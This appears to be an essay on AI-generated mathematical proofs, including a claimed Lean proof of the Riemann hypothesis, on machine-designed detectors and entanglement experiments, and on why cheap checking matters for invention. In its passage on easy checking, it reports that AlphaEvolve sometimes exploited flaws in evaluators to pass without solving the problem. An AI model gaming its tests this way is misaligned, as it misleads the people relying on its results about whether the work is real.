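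In the past, a very long logical proof almost always came with an understanding of why the theorem was true, because nobody could write the proof without it. AI can now produce such a proof without that understanding. De Toffoli and Duede compare the result to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which announces that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. They accept that a Lean proof provides certainty, but they think a real solution must be both intelligible and free of gaps.

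After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added a point about trust in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because anyone can, in principle, check them without taking another person's word. Someone who relies on Lean has to trust software instead. This is true, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Most mathematicians who use Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem have not checked it themselves, and anyone with a suitable computer can run several independent checkers on the Riemann proof.

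Human checking is also less reliable than machine checking. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page claimed proof of the same result. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. The manuscript was meant for people to understand, but it has not yet established the theorem.

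Others put reliability first. Thomas Hales, who led a project to use computers to check his own proof about stacking spheres, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and that science can depend on it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, treats the matter as settled and points out a large practical benefit. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the "if" is no longer needed, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

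The two sides agree that the theorem is true but disagree about what mathematicians want from a proof. A proof that settles a question from 1859 is fairly clearly an invention, even if nobody can follow it, because it is new, valuable and not obvious. Aspirin was likewise an invention, though people used it for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. De Toffoli and Duede are right that an explanation would add a great deal, but that would be a further achievement.

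It is less clear whether explanations will follow. Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon in September that solving a problem mainly with AI could spoil it as a source of further advances. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, matters less for its practical uses than for the methods people might develop while trying to solve it. Once the answer is known, they may have less reason to try. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving mathematicians the same academic credit for an original and illuminating explanation as they once received for a proof.

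Machines may supply some of the explanations, but a machine-written text can mislead. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with both a Lean proof and a written one. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two did not correspond, so the successful check of the Lean proof did not show that the written proof was correct.

### Instruments designed by machine

Unlike a proof, which only has to be valid, an instrument has to work in the physical world. Antennas that NASA designed with an evolutionary algorithm did so in 2006. More recent programs have designed whole experiments.

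Gravitational-wave detectors measure ripples in space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. A laser beam splits and travels along two arms several kilometres long, and a passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 new detector designs created by a program called Urania.

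Urania begins with a large grid of lasers, mirrors and other components, each with adjustable settings. A simulator calculates how sensitive the resulting detector would be, and the program repeatedly changes the settings to make it more sensitive. This can also change the layout, because setting a mirror to let all the light through has the same effect as removing it. The program uses no language model and learned nothing from human writing.

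In the simulations, some of the designs were much more sensitive than the best human ones. The most successful could observe a volume of space up to 50 times larger, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far (3.7³ ≈ 50). Krenn and his colleagues worked out the principles behind some of the best designs. But these detectors exist only in simulation. A real one would be very expensive and might have sources of noise that the simulator leaves out.

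A smaller design from Krenn's group has passed a physical test. Two particles are *entangled* if measurements on them are linked more closely than everyday physics allows. Physicists have known since the 1990s how to entangle two particles that have never met, but the usual method starts with two pairs that are already entangled and needs a special joint measurement. A program called PyTheus produced a simpler arrangement that needed neither. The researchers doubted it could work, but in 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University built a working version.

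### Why cheap checking matters

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is any good. If a test takes one second, a machine will on average find a good candidate in less than three hours. If a test takes four years and a company can run 100 tests at a time, testing 10,000 candidates will take 400 years.

In medicine, four years is a realistic time to wait for evidence that an invention works. In February 2021 the company Insilico Medicine announced a drug candidate for a serious lung disease. AI systems had helped identify the protein to target and the molecule. The results of a trial in 71 patients came out in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but the trial was small, and doctors need larger and longer ones to know how well the drug works. Mathematical results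 can be checked much faster. A reader can test the Jacobian counterexample with a pencil in a few minutes, and even the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof took only about a day to compile.

Inventors in slow fields therefore have to judge most of their candidates without testing them. These judgements can be unreliable, as Si and colleagues found with research ideas. Simulators help where the physics is well understood, as with antennas and lasers, but they help much less with a living body.

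Easy checking has a danger, because a machine may pass the test without solving the problem. Tao and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They found that it sometimes exploited flaws in an evaluator, such as gaps between the points at which the evaluator checked a condition, and they then had to write a stricter one. Lean proofs carry a similar risk, because a proof can be valid and still not prove what its description claims. In *Palomar* (2026), Tao announced a public registry of Lean proofs partly for this reason.

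### What people still contributed

In nearly all the mathematical cases, people chose the problem. Erdős asked about unit distances, Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and Riemann's question had been famous for more than a century. People had also already judged that solving the famous problems would matter. Developers mostly asked machines to solve known problems, so these cases do not show that machines cannot find good ones.

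People also supplied the tests. Developing the evaluators that AlphaEvolve relies on can take longer than any other part of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing what it produced. Even the Riemann proof, which computers checked in full, depended on people stating the hypothesis correctly in Lean.

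Important results have become harder to recognise as machines have produced more work. OpenAI's October release contained about 722 manuscripts. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of them unreadable and notes that by mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn at least three and corrected twelve. Number theorists quickly saw that the quasi-Riemann proof was the most important, but the hypothesis was already well known. A new technique in an obscure manuscript would be much easier to miss, and *What the Machine Invented* set out to find such techniques.

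There are signs that machines can do some of this too. Anthropic describes having earlier asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in trying it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Nobody had asked for that result, so Claude had to notice that it was worth reporting. It offered to write a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then examined how the work related to what was already known.
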